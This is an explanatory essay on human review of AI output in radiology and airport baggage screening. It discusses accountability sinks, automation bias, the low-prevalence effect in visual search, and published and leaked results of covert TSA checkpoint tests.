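# Human review of AI output in radiology and airport screening: missed cases and who answers for them

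## What is a human reviewer of AI for, and what is an accountability sink?

Human review of AI output means a person checks what an AI system has marked or cleared before anyone acts on it. In a hospital, that person is often a radiologist, a doctor who reads X-rays and other scans. At an airport, it is an officer who looks at X-ray images of bags. Medicine uses AI most in radiology. According to Knowable Magazine, radiology accounted for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by early 2026. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). People in the field call this keeping a "human in the loop".

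Suppose a hospital runs its chest X-rays through an AI that looks for tumours. The AI marks nothing on one patient's image. A radiologist, whose job is to check, sees no marks, looks the image over and signs the report as clear. A year later the patient is diagnosed with lung cancer, and the tumour is visible on the old X-ray. The radiologist might have seen it without the AI, or with more time, but the report still has the radiologist's name on it.

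### Who answers for the miss

Dan Davies introduced the term "accountability sink" in his book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) for an arrangement in which responsibility for a decision disappears. Working Library's reading note *Accountability sinks* quotes Davies as writing that a sink "has to break a link", so that feedback from the people a decision affects cannot change how the system runs. The note gives the example of a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff to improve a balance sheet. When a guest arrives and the room isn't ready, the clerk can offer a voucher but cannot hire cleaners, and the guest has no way to reach the executive.

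Davies adds what he calls the fundamental law of accountability, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they can change it. For some decisions, nobody involved can change the result. In *Balancing control and chaos, with Dan Davies*, he told the podcaster Patrick McKenzie that he is mainly interested in decision-making that organisations have industrialised so far that nobody can fairly attribute the result to a single person.

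The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses a different term, "moral crumple zone", for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. Whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as Elish puts it in a line quoted in *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023). *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article, gives the example of the US destroyer *John McCain*, which hit another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system let helmsmen transfer steering control without knowing it, and the notice showing which station had control was too small to read properly. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

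Cory Doctorow, a science fiction author and technology activist, has popularized Davies's term in arguments about AI, but he uses it for a person. When a newspaper supplement recommended books that a chatbot had invented, the public blamed the freelancer whose name was on the list. Doctorow wrote in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* that the freelancer's real job was to be the AI's accountability sink, "paid to take the blame for the AI's mistakes". *AI's "human in the loop" isn't* (2024), a post on his blog Pluralistic, applies both Davies's term and Elish's to the human reviewer.

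Davies uses "accountability sink" for a structure in which nobody answers. Doctorow uses it for a person who answers for something they could not control, and Elish's term fits that person better. The two can occur together. If a patient complains and the hospital disciplines the radiologist but leaves the AI, its settings and the workload as they were, someone has been blamed but the way the hospital reads X-rays has not changed. The link is still broken in Davies's sense, so finding someone to blame is no evidence that a system is accountable.

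### Doctorow's argument

Doctorow points out that a useful AI is right nearly all the time, so the person checking it finds nothing to correct in scan after scan and stops looking hard. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Doctorow says that a supervisor who is supposed to press the green button only when the machine is correct will inevitably end up pressing it without checking. He calls this "automation blindness".

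Doctorow relies on a 2022 review by the policy scholar Ben Green of research on human oversight of government algorithms. In Doctorow's summary, people defer to automated systems even against their own expertise, and experts who only review conclusions get worse at reaching their own. He also reports that showing reviewers the algorithm's reasoning makes them more deferential, and that these effects persist in people who know about them and have been trained to avoid them. The findings are a serious problem for human review wherever they hold, but they may not hold in radiology. The examples Doctorow takes from Green involve police officers using facial recognition and judges reviewing recommendations about families, which are quite different tasks from looking for a tumour on a scan.

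He also argues, in Pluralistic's *"Humans in the loop" must detect the hardest-to-spot errors, at superhuman speed*, that AI errors are unusually hard to see, because a system that produces the statistically most likely answer will make the most plausible-looking errors. His argument is about chatbots and code generators and may not apply to image detectors. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that otherwise reliable radiology systems make silly mistakes, unlike those humans make, which can lead radiologists to dismiss the AI altogether. But her example was a false alarm, which puts a mark on the screen that can look silly, while a missed tumour leaves no mark.

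Review also takes time. Doctorow likes the idea of an AI that gives radiologists a second opinion, but points out that it costs the hospital more, because it pays for the software and its radiologists get through fewer X-rays. In a 2026 interview, Democracy Now!'s *How to Think About AI*, he imagined a hospital whose ten radiologists cost $3 million a year and read a hundred X-rays a day each. AI companies, he said, want the hospital to fire nine of them, save $2.7 million, and have the tenth click OK on the AI's reports "a hundred times a minute". That exaggerates the rate. On his own figures, the remaining radiologist would have 1,000 X-rays a day, or about 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift, down from nearly five minutes.

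Doctorow says he is not predicting that radiologists will end up this way, and he concedes that they are in short supply and have a lot of market power. Knowable Magazine reports that their numbers are growing and are expected to rise by 26 percent or more over the next three decades. For radiology, then, the squeeze on time is a warning about what a cost-cutting hospital would want. The freelancer with the invented books is closer to an actual case, since he was practically the sole author of a 64-page supplement.

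What remains is the signature. When the AI misses something and a patient dies, Doctorow says, the hospital blames the radiologist who clicked OK.

The argument's claims about vigilance and blame could each be true without the other. Reviewers might stay alert and still be blamed for misses that nobody could have caught in 29 seconds, or their attention might fade while courts and hospitals blame the AI's maker. Experiments on readers can test the claim about vigilance, but evidence about blame has to come from court cases and research such as mock-jury studies.

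Doctorow's other favourite example is the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers. Pluralistic's *Humans are not perfectly vigilant* (2024) says TSA officers are good at spotting harmless shampoo bottles and yet "miss nearly every gun and bomb" that testers smuggle past them. He states this as fact, and covert tests of checkpoints can check it. Even if it is true, it supports a different claim from the one about the radiologist, and either claim could be true without the other. Doctorow mentions no AI at the checkpoint. In his account, the officer misses the gun because guns are rare and bottles are common, while the radiologist misses the tumour because an AI has usually been right before.

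### What the reviewer is there to do

Whether human review works depends on its purpose, which organisations often don't state. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop may play. Three matter most for the radiologist and the baggage screener. One is correcting the AI, which includes catching its errors and supplying context it lacks.

A human reviewer's obvious job is to catch errors. Michigan once used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud, and a later audit found that 93 percent of its fully automated accusations were wrong. When a human reviewer had taken part, 44 percent were wrong. That is still a terrible error rate, so the example shows that a reviewer can help but guarantees very little.

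Supplying context is a separate job, because the AI's output may be sound for most people. The article's example is a program that estimates a treatment's risk by assuming that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions should adjust the estimate.

A reviewer may also be there to justify a decision by giving the patient or passenger reasons, which a machine often cannot do. This is harmless if the reasons are the real ones. Crootof and colleagues warn that a human can make a decision look more legitimate even if the explanation is inaccurate, and that someone who does not understand the AI's output can offer little more than a rationalisation.

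Finally, the reviewer may be there to carry responsibility. Crootof and colleagues think this can be fair when the human has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A radiologist can overrule the AI, see the image and draw on years of training. Five minutes per image is probably enough time, but 29 seconds probably isn't, and the radiologist's signature is then a weaker reason to hold them responsible. Crootof and colleagues use "liability sponge", a phrase from Elish and Tim Hwang, for people who bear liability without real authority over the outcome.

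The remaining roles include slowing a process down, preserving jobs and showing that somebody did something about the risk. A reviewer can fill several of these roles at once, and can do well in one while failing in another. Once a radiologist signs, the hospital has someone to carry responsibility, but if it also wants errors caught, it has to find out how many the radiologist catches.

### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

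A yes-or-no task has four possible combinations, and the reviewer has to do something different in each. The "target" is whatever the search is for, such as a cancer or a weapon.

| | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| **AI marks the case** | True positive: the reviewer should confirm it | False positive: the reviewer should dismiss it |
| **AI marks nothing** | False negative, or AI miss: the reviewer has to find the target without a prompt | True negative: the reviewer should leave it alone |

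Sensitivity, or the hit rate, is the share of cases with a target in which a reader or an AI detects it. Specificity is the share of cases without a target that the reader or AI clears. Prevalence is the share of all cases that contain a target, and positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. Raising sensitivity usually lowers specificity. For example, an AI set to catch more cancers usually also flags more healthy people.

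Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine the hypothetical case of an AI that detects 95 percent of the lung nodules on chest scans, where radiologists detect 90 percent. If the AI detected cancers at the same rate, had a specificity of 90 percent, and read 100,000 scans, of which 1,000 showed a cancer, it would find 950 cancers and miss 50. It would also raise 9,900 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of the scans it flagged would show a cancer (its positive predictive value). Of the 89,150 scans it cleared, 50 would contain a cancer, or about one in 1,800.

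So the reviewer has two different tasks. Ten out of eleven alarms are wrong, which gives the reviewer many to overrule. Among the cleared scans, a reviewer who always agrees with the AI will be right more than 99.9 percent of the time but will miss all 50 cancers.

Langlotz argues that a radiologist will find some of what the AI missed, because the two have different kinds of intelligence. If their misses were unrelated, a radiologist with 90 percent sensitivity would find 45 of the 50 tumours the AI missed. If the AI missed only tumours that radiologists also miss, the radiologist would find none. The number for any real system is presumably in between. Both figures assume that the radiologist looks at a cleared scan as carefully as at any other.

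An overall score can hide a reviewer's failure to catch the AI's misses. As long as the reviewer accepts the AI's correct alarms, the pair will find at least 950 cancers, more than the 900 the radiologist finds alone, even if the reviewer finds none that the AI missed. Evidence that radiologists do better with AI than without it therefore doesn't show that they catch its misses. The reviewer's hit rate on the cases the AI missed measures this directly.

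### Deference, and the order of looking

An AI can lower that hit rate through automation bias or automation complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or the absence of one, despite other evidence. Automation complacency is a loss of vigilance that comes from working with a reliable system. Knowable Magazine links complacency to false negatives in particular but says automation bias can also involve negative results, so the terms overlap. In the opening case, a radiologist would show automation bias by noticing a faint shadow but dismissing it because the AI left it unmarked, and complacency by never looking properly at that part of the lung. Kottler says that in both, the AI changes a radiologist's level of suspicion without the radiologist realising it.

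How well a reviewer can check the AI depends largely on when they see its output. In concurrent reading, the AI's marks are already on the image when the reviewer first examines it, so both bias and complacency can affect the review from the start. Alarm-only screening restricts review further, because people see only the cases the AI flags and the machine clears the rest. Even an alert reviewer therefore cannot catch a case the AI missed.

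In independent first reading, the reviewer records a judgment before seeing the AI's. Doctorow favours this kind of second opinion, in which the radiologist looks at the X-ray again if the two judgments disagree. The AI cannot influence the first look, but a radiologist who spotted a tumour may still dismiss it after learning that the AI found nothing. This method takes as long as reading without AI, plus the time for second looks, and the reviewer still has to find one cancer among every hundred scans.

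## Why do people miss rare targets even without AI?

People miss more of what they are looking for when it rarely appears, with or without an AI. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). They asked volunteers, who were not trained screeners, to look for a tool in cluttered pictures a little like X-rays of luggage. The volunteers could look for as long as they wanted and learned after each picture whether they had answered correctly. They missed about 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, about 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

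The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, so something about the searchers must have changed.

### A stricter standard of evidence

Signal detection theory can describe the change. Suppose every picture gives the searcher some evidence that a tool is there. Pictures with tools give more on average, but a spanner seen end-on may give very little, and a toy with a long handle may give a lot, so the two ranges overlap. Discriminability (d', or "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Psychologists often call it "sensitivity", which in radiology means the hit rate. The decision criterion, c, describes how much evidence the searcher needs before answering yes. A searcher who adopts a stricter criterion will miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms, even if they can tell tools from toys as well as before.

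Both quantities follow from the hit rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of target-free pictures in which the searcher reports a target:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. When c is 0, the searcher favours neither answer. The higher c is, the more the searcher leans towards answering "nothing there".

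Fleck and Mitroff's figures in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) show this well. They closely replicated the 2005 experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Ten of them could not take back an answer. The table gives their average error rates, with d' and c calculated from those averages.

| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d' | c |
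|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Misses tripled while d' stayed about the same. The close match in d' is probably partly luck, since each false-alarm rate rests on only four to seven wrong key presses, but the wider literature shows the same pattern. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion for reporting a target was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, while d' showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the published record may exaggerate the effect. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. Still, the shift is so large that unpublished null results are unlikely to overturn it. Caruso and colleagues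 also found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

A stricter criterion for reporting a target is often sensible when targets are rare. Imagine a shadow on an X-ray that is 20 times as likely to appear when there is a tumour as when there isn't. In a clinic where half of all patients have tumours, a patient with that shadow has a 95 percent chance of having one. In a clinic where one patient in a hundred does, the chance is only 17 percent, because healthy patients far outnumber those with tumours and some of them have the shadow too. A reader would therefore be right most often by reporting the shadow in the first clinic and ignoring it in the second. But that is the wrong goal when a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary follow-up scan.

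### Giving up sooner

Searchers also stop earlier when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading account, the dual-threshold model, in which the searcher has a quitting threshold as well as a criterion. The quitting threshold sets how long they look before answering that nothing is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of eye-tracking research on baggage screening, reports that people look directly at fewer objects in each image as prevalence falls. A lenient criterion does not help them recognise a knife they never looked at.

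Quitting early can lower false alarms as well as hits, because the searcher also sees fewer misleading objects. A strict criterion has the same effect, so researchers can't clearly tell the two apart from error rates alone. Most searchers probably do some of both.

In a later set of experiments, Wolfe and several colleagues tried to slow volunteers down by giving them "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, but the volunteers still missed a lot of targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* counts seven remedies in that set, including having two people search together. The only one that raised detection was putting short bursts of pictures in which targets were common, with feedback, between long runs in which they were rare. After the bursts, people used a looser criterion for reporting a target, so they also raised more false alarms.

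Adding more people does not reliably help either, because rarity biases them all in the same direction, and if most people miss a target, a majority vote will usually miss it too. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) pooled several people's judgments of the same images. Pooling usually reduced errors, but the crowds still missed targets more often when they were rarer. When only 10 percent of images contained a target, labellers in one group individually missed more than half of the targets, and pooling their judgments made the results worse.

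### Were they just pressing the wrong key?

Fleck and Mitroff suggested a different explanation. After hundreds of pictures without a tool, searchers are already moving to press the "no tool" key when a tool appears, so they see it but answer too quickly. If so, the volunteers were making errors of action, and the experiments might explain little about why a radiologist misses a tumour.

To test this, Fleck and Mitroff gave their other ten volunteers a key for reversing their previous answer. Before corrections, these ten missed 8, 19 and 27 percent of the tools as prevalence fell from 50 to 10 to 2 percent, much like the group without the key. After corrections, they missed 4, 10 and 10 percent, and the remaining differences could have been due to chance. They used the key almost entirely to fix misses. Volunteers without the key also slowed down just after a miss, though nobody had told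 them they were wrong, which suggests that some of them knew.

That experiment is good evidence that some laboratory misses are slips of the finger, but its pictures were easier to interpret than X-rays of luggage. The objects sat apart on a white background, so anyone who glimpsed a hammer knew it was a hammer. In an X-ray of a suitcase, objects overlap and show through each other. In reply, Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe used realistic X-ray images of luggage in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009), and found that letting people correct their answers did not remove the prevalence effect. A correction key helps only people who realise they have made a mistake, and someone who mistook a gun for a hairdryer, or never looked at it, has no reason to press it.

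Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that the effect mattered much in radiology. Radiologists typically spent 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 images a day, whereas Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers spent under three seconds on each picture. They also cited a large study by the radiology researcher David Gur and colleagues that found no significant effect of prevalence on readers' accuracy.

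In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) point out that Gur's measure of accuracy can stay the same while the pattern of errors changes, since it doesn't register a shift in criterion. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancers remained at about 1 percent of cases. Each mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists. Six of the 14 later read all 100 in a single laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were visible enough that all six laboratory readers found them.

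The comparison is imperfect, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. The radiologists knew they were in an experiment when they read the high-prevalence set, and only some of them took part in both halves. The false-positive rate was 20 percent in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Those figures give a d' of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a stricter criterion doesn't explain the whole gap. The radiologists may also have stopped looking sooner in the clinic, or 50 cancers may be too few to estimate d' precisely. Either way, these experts had time to look and still missed more cancers when cancers were rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that researchers have found the effect in trained TSA officers too.

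### Extremely rare targets

Targets much rarer than one in a hundred are hard to study because a volunteer would have to search 50,000 images to see 50 targets at a prevalence of 0.1 percent. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs got around this by using data from *Airport Scanner*, a phone game in which players look for banned items in simulated X-rays of carry-on bags. The app supplied data from about 200 million searches.

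Of the game's 78 kinds of banned item, 30 each appeared in fewer than 0.15 percent of searches. Players found these items only 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared in more than 1 percent of searches, according to the Association for Psychological Science article *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The research paper, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2013), reports a logarithmic relationship between how often an item appeared and how often players found it, meaning that each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

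These frequencies are for individual items. A player might see banned items fairly often but almost never see one particular kind of explosive. Mitroff thinks real searches work the same way. About 0.5 percent of screening mammograms show a cancer, but one sign of cancer, a distortion in the structure of the breast tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05 percent. A radiologist who is used to finding cancers as lumps may therefore be poorly prepared for one that appears as a distortion.

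A phone game is weak evidence of how much a professional would miss, though. A player who misses a stick of dynamite puts no one in danger. *Repeated exposure to task-relevant and task-irrelevant information* (2026), another study of the game, explains that players earn bonus points for clearing safe bags faster, which rewards them for stopping early. They also get feedback after every bag, and Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after each answer makes the criterion shift larger. Players get little practice with items they almost never see, so some of the 65-point gap may come from not knowing what those items look like. A hospital has reason to worry about very rare signs of cancer, but it shouldn't expect its radiologists to miss 73 percent of them.

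### When an AI sorts the cases

An AI that sorts cases changes how rare the target is in front of the reviewer. Take 1,000 screening mammograms, of which six show a cancer. An AI flags 100 of them and catches 85 percent of the cancers. On average, the results look like this:

| | Exams | Cancers | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exams | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% |
| Flagged by the AI | 100 | 5.1 | 5.1% |
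| Cleared by the AI | 900 | 0.9 | 0.1% |

About five in 100 flagged exams contain a cancer, compared with one in 1,000 cleared exams. Cancer is about eight times as common in the flagged group as in the full set, and one-sixth as common in the cleared group.

If a radiologist knows whether the AI flagged or cleared an exam, the prevalence effect predicts a looser criterion and a longer search for flagged exams, so the radiologist should find a larger share of the cancers but raise more false alarms. For cleared exams, it predicts a stricter criterion, a shorter search and a larger share of cancers missed. Every cancer that the AI missed is in the cleared group, so the radiologist would be least watchful on the exams where only they can catch the error. This could happen even if they placed no special trust in the AI and responded only to how rarely those exams contain a cancer.

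The pair's overall score could hide this, as with the chest scans earlier. Suppose, using invented rates, a radiologist working alone finds 80 percent of cancers, and the AI's sorting raises this to 90 percent in the flagged group but cuts it to 30 percent in the cleared group. Over 10,000 mammograms, the radiologist would find about five more of the 51 flagged cancers and four or five fewer of the nine that the AI missed, so the total would still rise slightly.

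All of this is a prediction. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, make the same prediction for cleared exams, but their experiment tested the opposite case, in which cancer is common. They gave new readers 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without saying how many cancers there were. The original screening radiologists had caught 61 percent of the cancers and correctly cleared 98 percent of the healthy women. The new readers, working without AI, caught 81 percent and cleared only 67 percent. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and loosened their standard for calling an exam suspicious. That fits the prediction for flagged exams, but the two sets of readers were different people, the new ones couldn't see earlier mammograms for comparison, and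 cancer was ten times as common as in the flagged group above.

The size of the effect in the cleared group is even less certain. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled set the low prevalence between 2 and 5 percent, and very few went below 1 percent. Cancer prevalence in ordinary breast screening is already below 1 percent, so radiologists may be about as strict as they will get. Evans and colleagues assumed something like this when they judged that raising the clinic's cancer rate from 0.3 to 1 percent would hardly affect its readers. The logarithmic curve from *Airport Scanner* suggests otherwise, because on it a fall in prevalence from 0.6 to 0.1 percent lowers the detection rate about as much as a fall from 6 to 1 percent.

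The effect may also depend on feedback, which radiologists seldom get immediately. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared searches in which 80 percent and 20 percent of displays contained a target. With feedback after each answer, 106 volunteers missed more targets when targets were rarer. Without it, a separate group of 98 showed no reliable change in misses and raised more false alarms, perhaps because they suspected they were overlooking something. A lack of feedback might therefore protect a reviewer who doesn't know how rare the target is. But Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers had no feedback either, and they missed more rare tools after reading on the screen that tools would be rare. Radiologists are told much the same thing when they open a list that an AI has marked as low risk.

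Experiments that combine rare targets with computer prompts have had mixed results. In one, described in AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, students looked for targets using software that marked suspicious spots. They were much less likely to find a target that the software had left unmarked, especially when targets were rare. But Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found no prevalence effect with computer prompts when people looked for a range of targets, which is closer to a radiologist's job than looking for one.

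*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in a German screening programme spent a median of 16 seconds on exams that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. They may have stopped searching sooner on the tagged exams because they expected to find nothing. But the AI presumably tags the plainest images as normal, and these take less time to read properly.

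## What do tests of TSA officers show?

Doctorow's claim about airports concerns working TSA officers, but most research on rare targets has tested students, other volunteers or people playing a game. The evidence on officers consists of one published experiment with new recruits and a series of covert tests, whose results the government mostly keeps secret.

### An experiment with new officers

In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested 125 TSA officers who had just finished training. The test was part of their final evaluation, so they had good reason to try hard. The officers searched X-rays of five sets of simulated bags for guns, knives and bombs. In the first three sets, no more than one bag in 20 contained a threat, and nobody told the officers whether their answers were right. In the fourth, half the bags contained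 a threat, and the officers got feedback. In the fifth, threats were rare again.

The officers missed a smaller share of the threats in the fourth set than in the first three, so their training had not protected them from the prevalence effect. They also did better in the fifth set than in the first three, even though threats had become rare again. In the Scientific American podcast *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Hopkin suggests that airports could use this by showing officers a run of simulated weapons before they start on real bags.

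The officers needed less evidence to report a threat in the fifth set than at the start, as the laboratory volunteers did after bursts of common targets. At a checkpoint, somebody has to open a harmless bag for each extra false alarm.

The experiment doesn't show exactly why the officers improved. The fourth set introduced common threats and feedback together, so either could have helped. The fifth set always came last, so some of the gain may be due to practice. A group that saw five sets of rare threats in a row would have helped separate these explanations. The fifth set also came straight after the fourth, so it's unclear whether the benefit would last through a shift.

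Real guns are also far rarer than one bag in 20. Officers found 7.4 guns per million passengers in 2024, or about one for every 135,000 people, according to Neavling's *For the First Time Since 2020, Guns Seized at TSA Checkpoints Drop*. The experiment shows that rarity makes trained officers miss more, but it cannot show how much they miss at an airport.

### The 2015 tests

Covert tests come closer to measuring that. Undercover staff pose as passengers and try to get mock weapons or explosives past a working checkpoint. In June 2015, Fishel, Thomas and colleagues reported for ABC News, in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, that the TSA had failed 67 of 70 such tests, or about 96 percent. They got the figure from officials who knew the results of the tests, which were run by the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department.

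DHS has kept the results secret, but the Inspector General, John Roth (2015), described the tests in public testimony to Congress, *TSA: Security Gaps*. His auditors ran them at eight airports of different sizes, including some that use private screeners. The results were consistent across every airport, and Roth called them "disappointing and troubling". If the leaked count covers those eight airports, screeners caught nothing at five or more of them, because they passed only three tests in total.

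Roth said that the auditors who carried out the 2015 tests had no special knowledge or training. This doesn't fit the TSA's earlier defence that the testers were unusually skilled. In 2013 its administrator, John Pistole, had called them "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. Roth also told a House subcommittee that the TSA's own covert tests had produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

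Seventy tests is a small sample, but the result was so lopsided that sampling error matters little. If the tests were independent and the leaked count is right, the underlying failure rate was probably between 88 and 99 percent, though it is much harder to say what kind of failure that rate measures.

### What counts as a failure

A checkpoint passes a test only if it stops the item. Roth said the auditors had tested the whole system rather than separate parts of it, and that they found failures of technology and procedure as well as human error. He did not publicly break the failures down by type.

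Roth's *Frustrated Travelers* (2016), testimony to a Senate committee, says the tests evaluated the TSA's Automated Target Recognition software together with the officers using it. This software examines the output of a body scanner and highlights possible threats on the same generic outline of a person for every passenger. The TSA adopted the outline to protect privacy, so the officer never sees an image of the passenger's body.

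With no image to check, the officer is doing alarm-only screening, so a miss by the software is little evidence of how vigilant they were. Other failures were clearly human. In one test that Fishel and colleagues describe, a metal detector raised an alarm, but the officers who then searched the tester by hand didn't find the item. The 67 failures include both kinds, and the public can't know how many there were of each.

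Researchers have nevertheless applied the figure to people reading X-rays. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the ABC News report when it says that baggage screeners have miss rates as high as 95 percent. But Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening* says the very high failure rates in 2015 were in the use of body scanners. Spotting a gun in an X-ray of a bag is quite a different task from finding an object during a body search.

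The tests also didn't compare officers working with automated detection to officers working without it, so they can't show whether the software helped, did nothing or made the officers less careful.

### Later tests

The Inspector General tested checkpoints again in 2017. The public summary, DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), is a single paragraph. It reports that the auditors found vulnerabilities in officer performance, equipment and procedures, and made eight recommendations. It doesn't give the failure rate or the number of tests.

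The published rates again come from leaks. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source who said that checkpoints had failed more than half the time. When ABC News asked whether the rate was 80 percent, the source answered, "You are in the ballpark." Other press reports put it at about 70 percent. The source also said that the TSA had done better than in 2015, which fits either number. The training academy that the TSA opened after the 2015 tests may have helped, but the auditors may also have used different items or tested different parts of the checkpoint.

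*Aviation Security* (2019), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes two programmes of covert testing at the TSA. The TSA's Inspection office tested the whole system, including the machines, and in one case ran 280 tests of a single scenario at larger airports. Its Security Operations office tested only whether officers followed the screening procedures, so its results should come closer to showing how often officers themselves miss items. GAO calculated detection rates for 12,000 of these tests from the 2017 fiscal year and about 3,600 from the first half of 2018.

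The rates are classified, and they may not have been reliable. GAO compared tests run by local airport staff with the same tests run by headquarters staff, and concluded that Security Operations could not ensure the quality of its results. According to GAO's follow-up to its recommendations, the TSA then did its own review, found neither set of results reliable enough for national analysis, and in 2020 introduced Index Testing, which tracks detection rates for certain items at selected airports. So before 2020, the TSA itself seems to have had no reliable national figure for how often its officers missed things.

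GAO also looked at what happened after a failed test. By law, an officer who fails must stop doing that part of the job until they have completed remedial training. The TSA was slower to address problems with the system. The Inspection office had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a process that the TSA set up in 2015 to fix them, and by September 2018 the process had formally resolved none. In some cases, the TSA took up to seven months to decide which office should start work. Failed tests reliably had consequences for the individual officer, but there were often long delays before anyone who could change the equipment or procedures acted on them, which is close to what Davies means by a broken link.

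Tests since then have produced even less public information. DHS Office of Inspector General's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) reports problems with people, procedures and equipment, again without numbers. In November 2025, the Inspector General issued another report on checkpoints. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, DHS classified a key finding as Top Secret and allowed only 13 people to see it, none of them in the TSA's leadership. Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security secretary, testified that the department had carried out all the recommendations. The Inspector General wrote in March 2026 that his office had received no evidence of this and that the TSA had still not formally responded.

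### Bottles and guns

In Pluralistic's *Supervised AI isn't* (2023), Doctorow claims that TSA officers are very good at spotting bottles but miss nearly every gun and bomb that testers carry, and he attributes the difference to practice. Officers spend all day finding forgotten water bottles, he writes, but see weapons only in exercises or when a traveller forgets one. He says the brain reuses the cells it had set aside for tasks it no longer practises.

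According to the leaked 2015 result, checkpoints missed nearly every test item, though these were failures of the whole checkpoint and not just of the officers. "Nearly every" is too strong for 2017, when checkpoints apparently stopped between a fifth and a third of the test items. No later figure is public.

There is no direct evidence that officers are better at finding bottles than weapons, because no published test gives a hit rate for bottles. Officers could be missing many bottles without anyone knowing, since a passenger whose forgotten water gets through has no reason to report it. Testing the claim would require hiding bottles and weapons equally well in similar bags and comparing how often the same officers found each.

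The 2013 experiment supports the idea that officers miss more threats when threats are rare, but it doesn't support Doctorow's explanation. The officers showed this effect even though they were fresh from training and hadn't spent years looking at water bottles. They then improved within a single set of bags. If their brains had reassigned the cells needed to recognise a gun, they probably wouldn't have recovered so fast. A change in how much evidence they wanted before reporting a threat explains the quick improvement much better.

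That quick recovery also counts against Doctorow's broader conclusion that the failure to stay vigilant for rare events is "an inescapable, biological aspect of human cognition". The officers partly overcame that failure, at least briefly, when the experimenters changed what they saw.

Practice probably also matters because learning to find one kind of object may not help with another. The University of Illinois News Bureau describes an experiment in which 16 young adults trained to find knives in X-rays of luggage. They got better at it, but the improvement didn't carry over when the researchers changed the sizes of the knives. If learning is that specific, years of finding bottles won't teach an officer to recognise a bomb. That isn't enough to support Doctorow's argument, which depends on practice with bottles making officers worse at finding weapons.

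Some weak evidence supports this. *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (Medical Xpress, 2013) reports the *Airport Scanner* study's suggestion that common items may crowd out rare ones, but that study looked at people playing a game.

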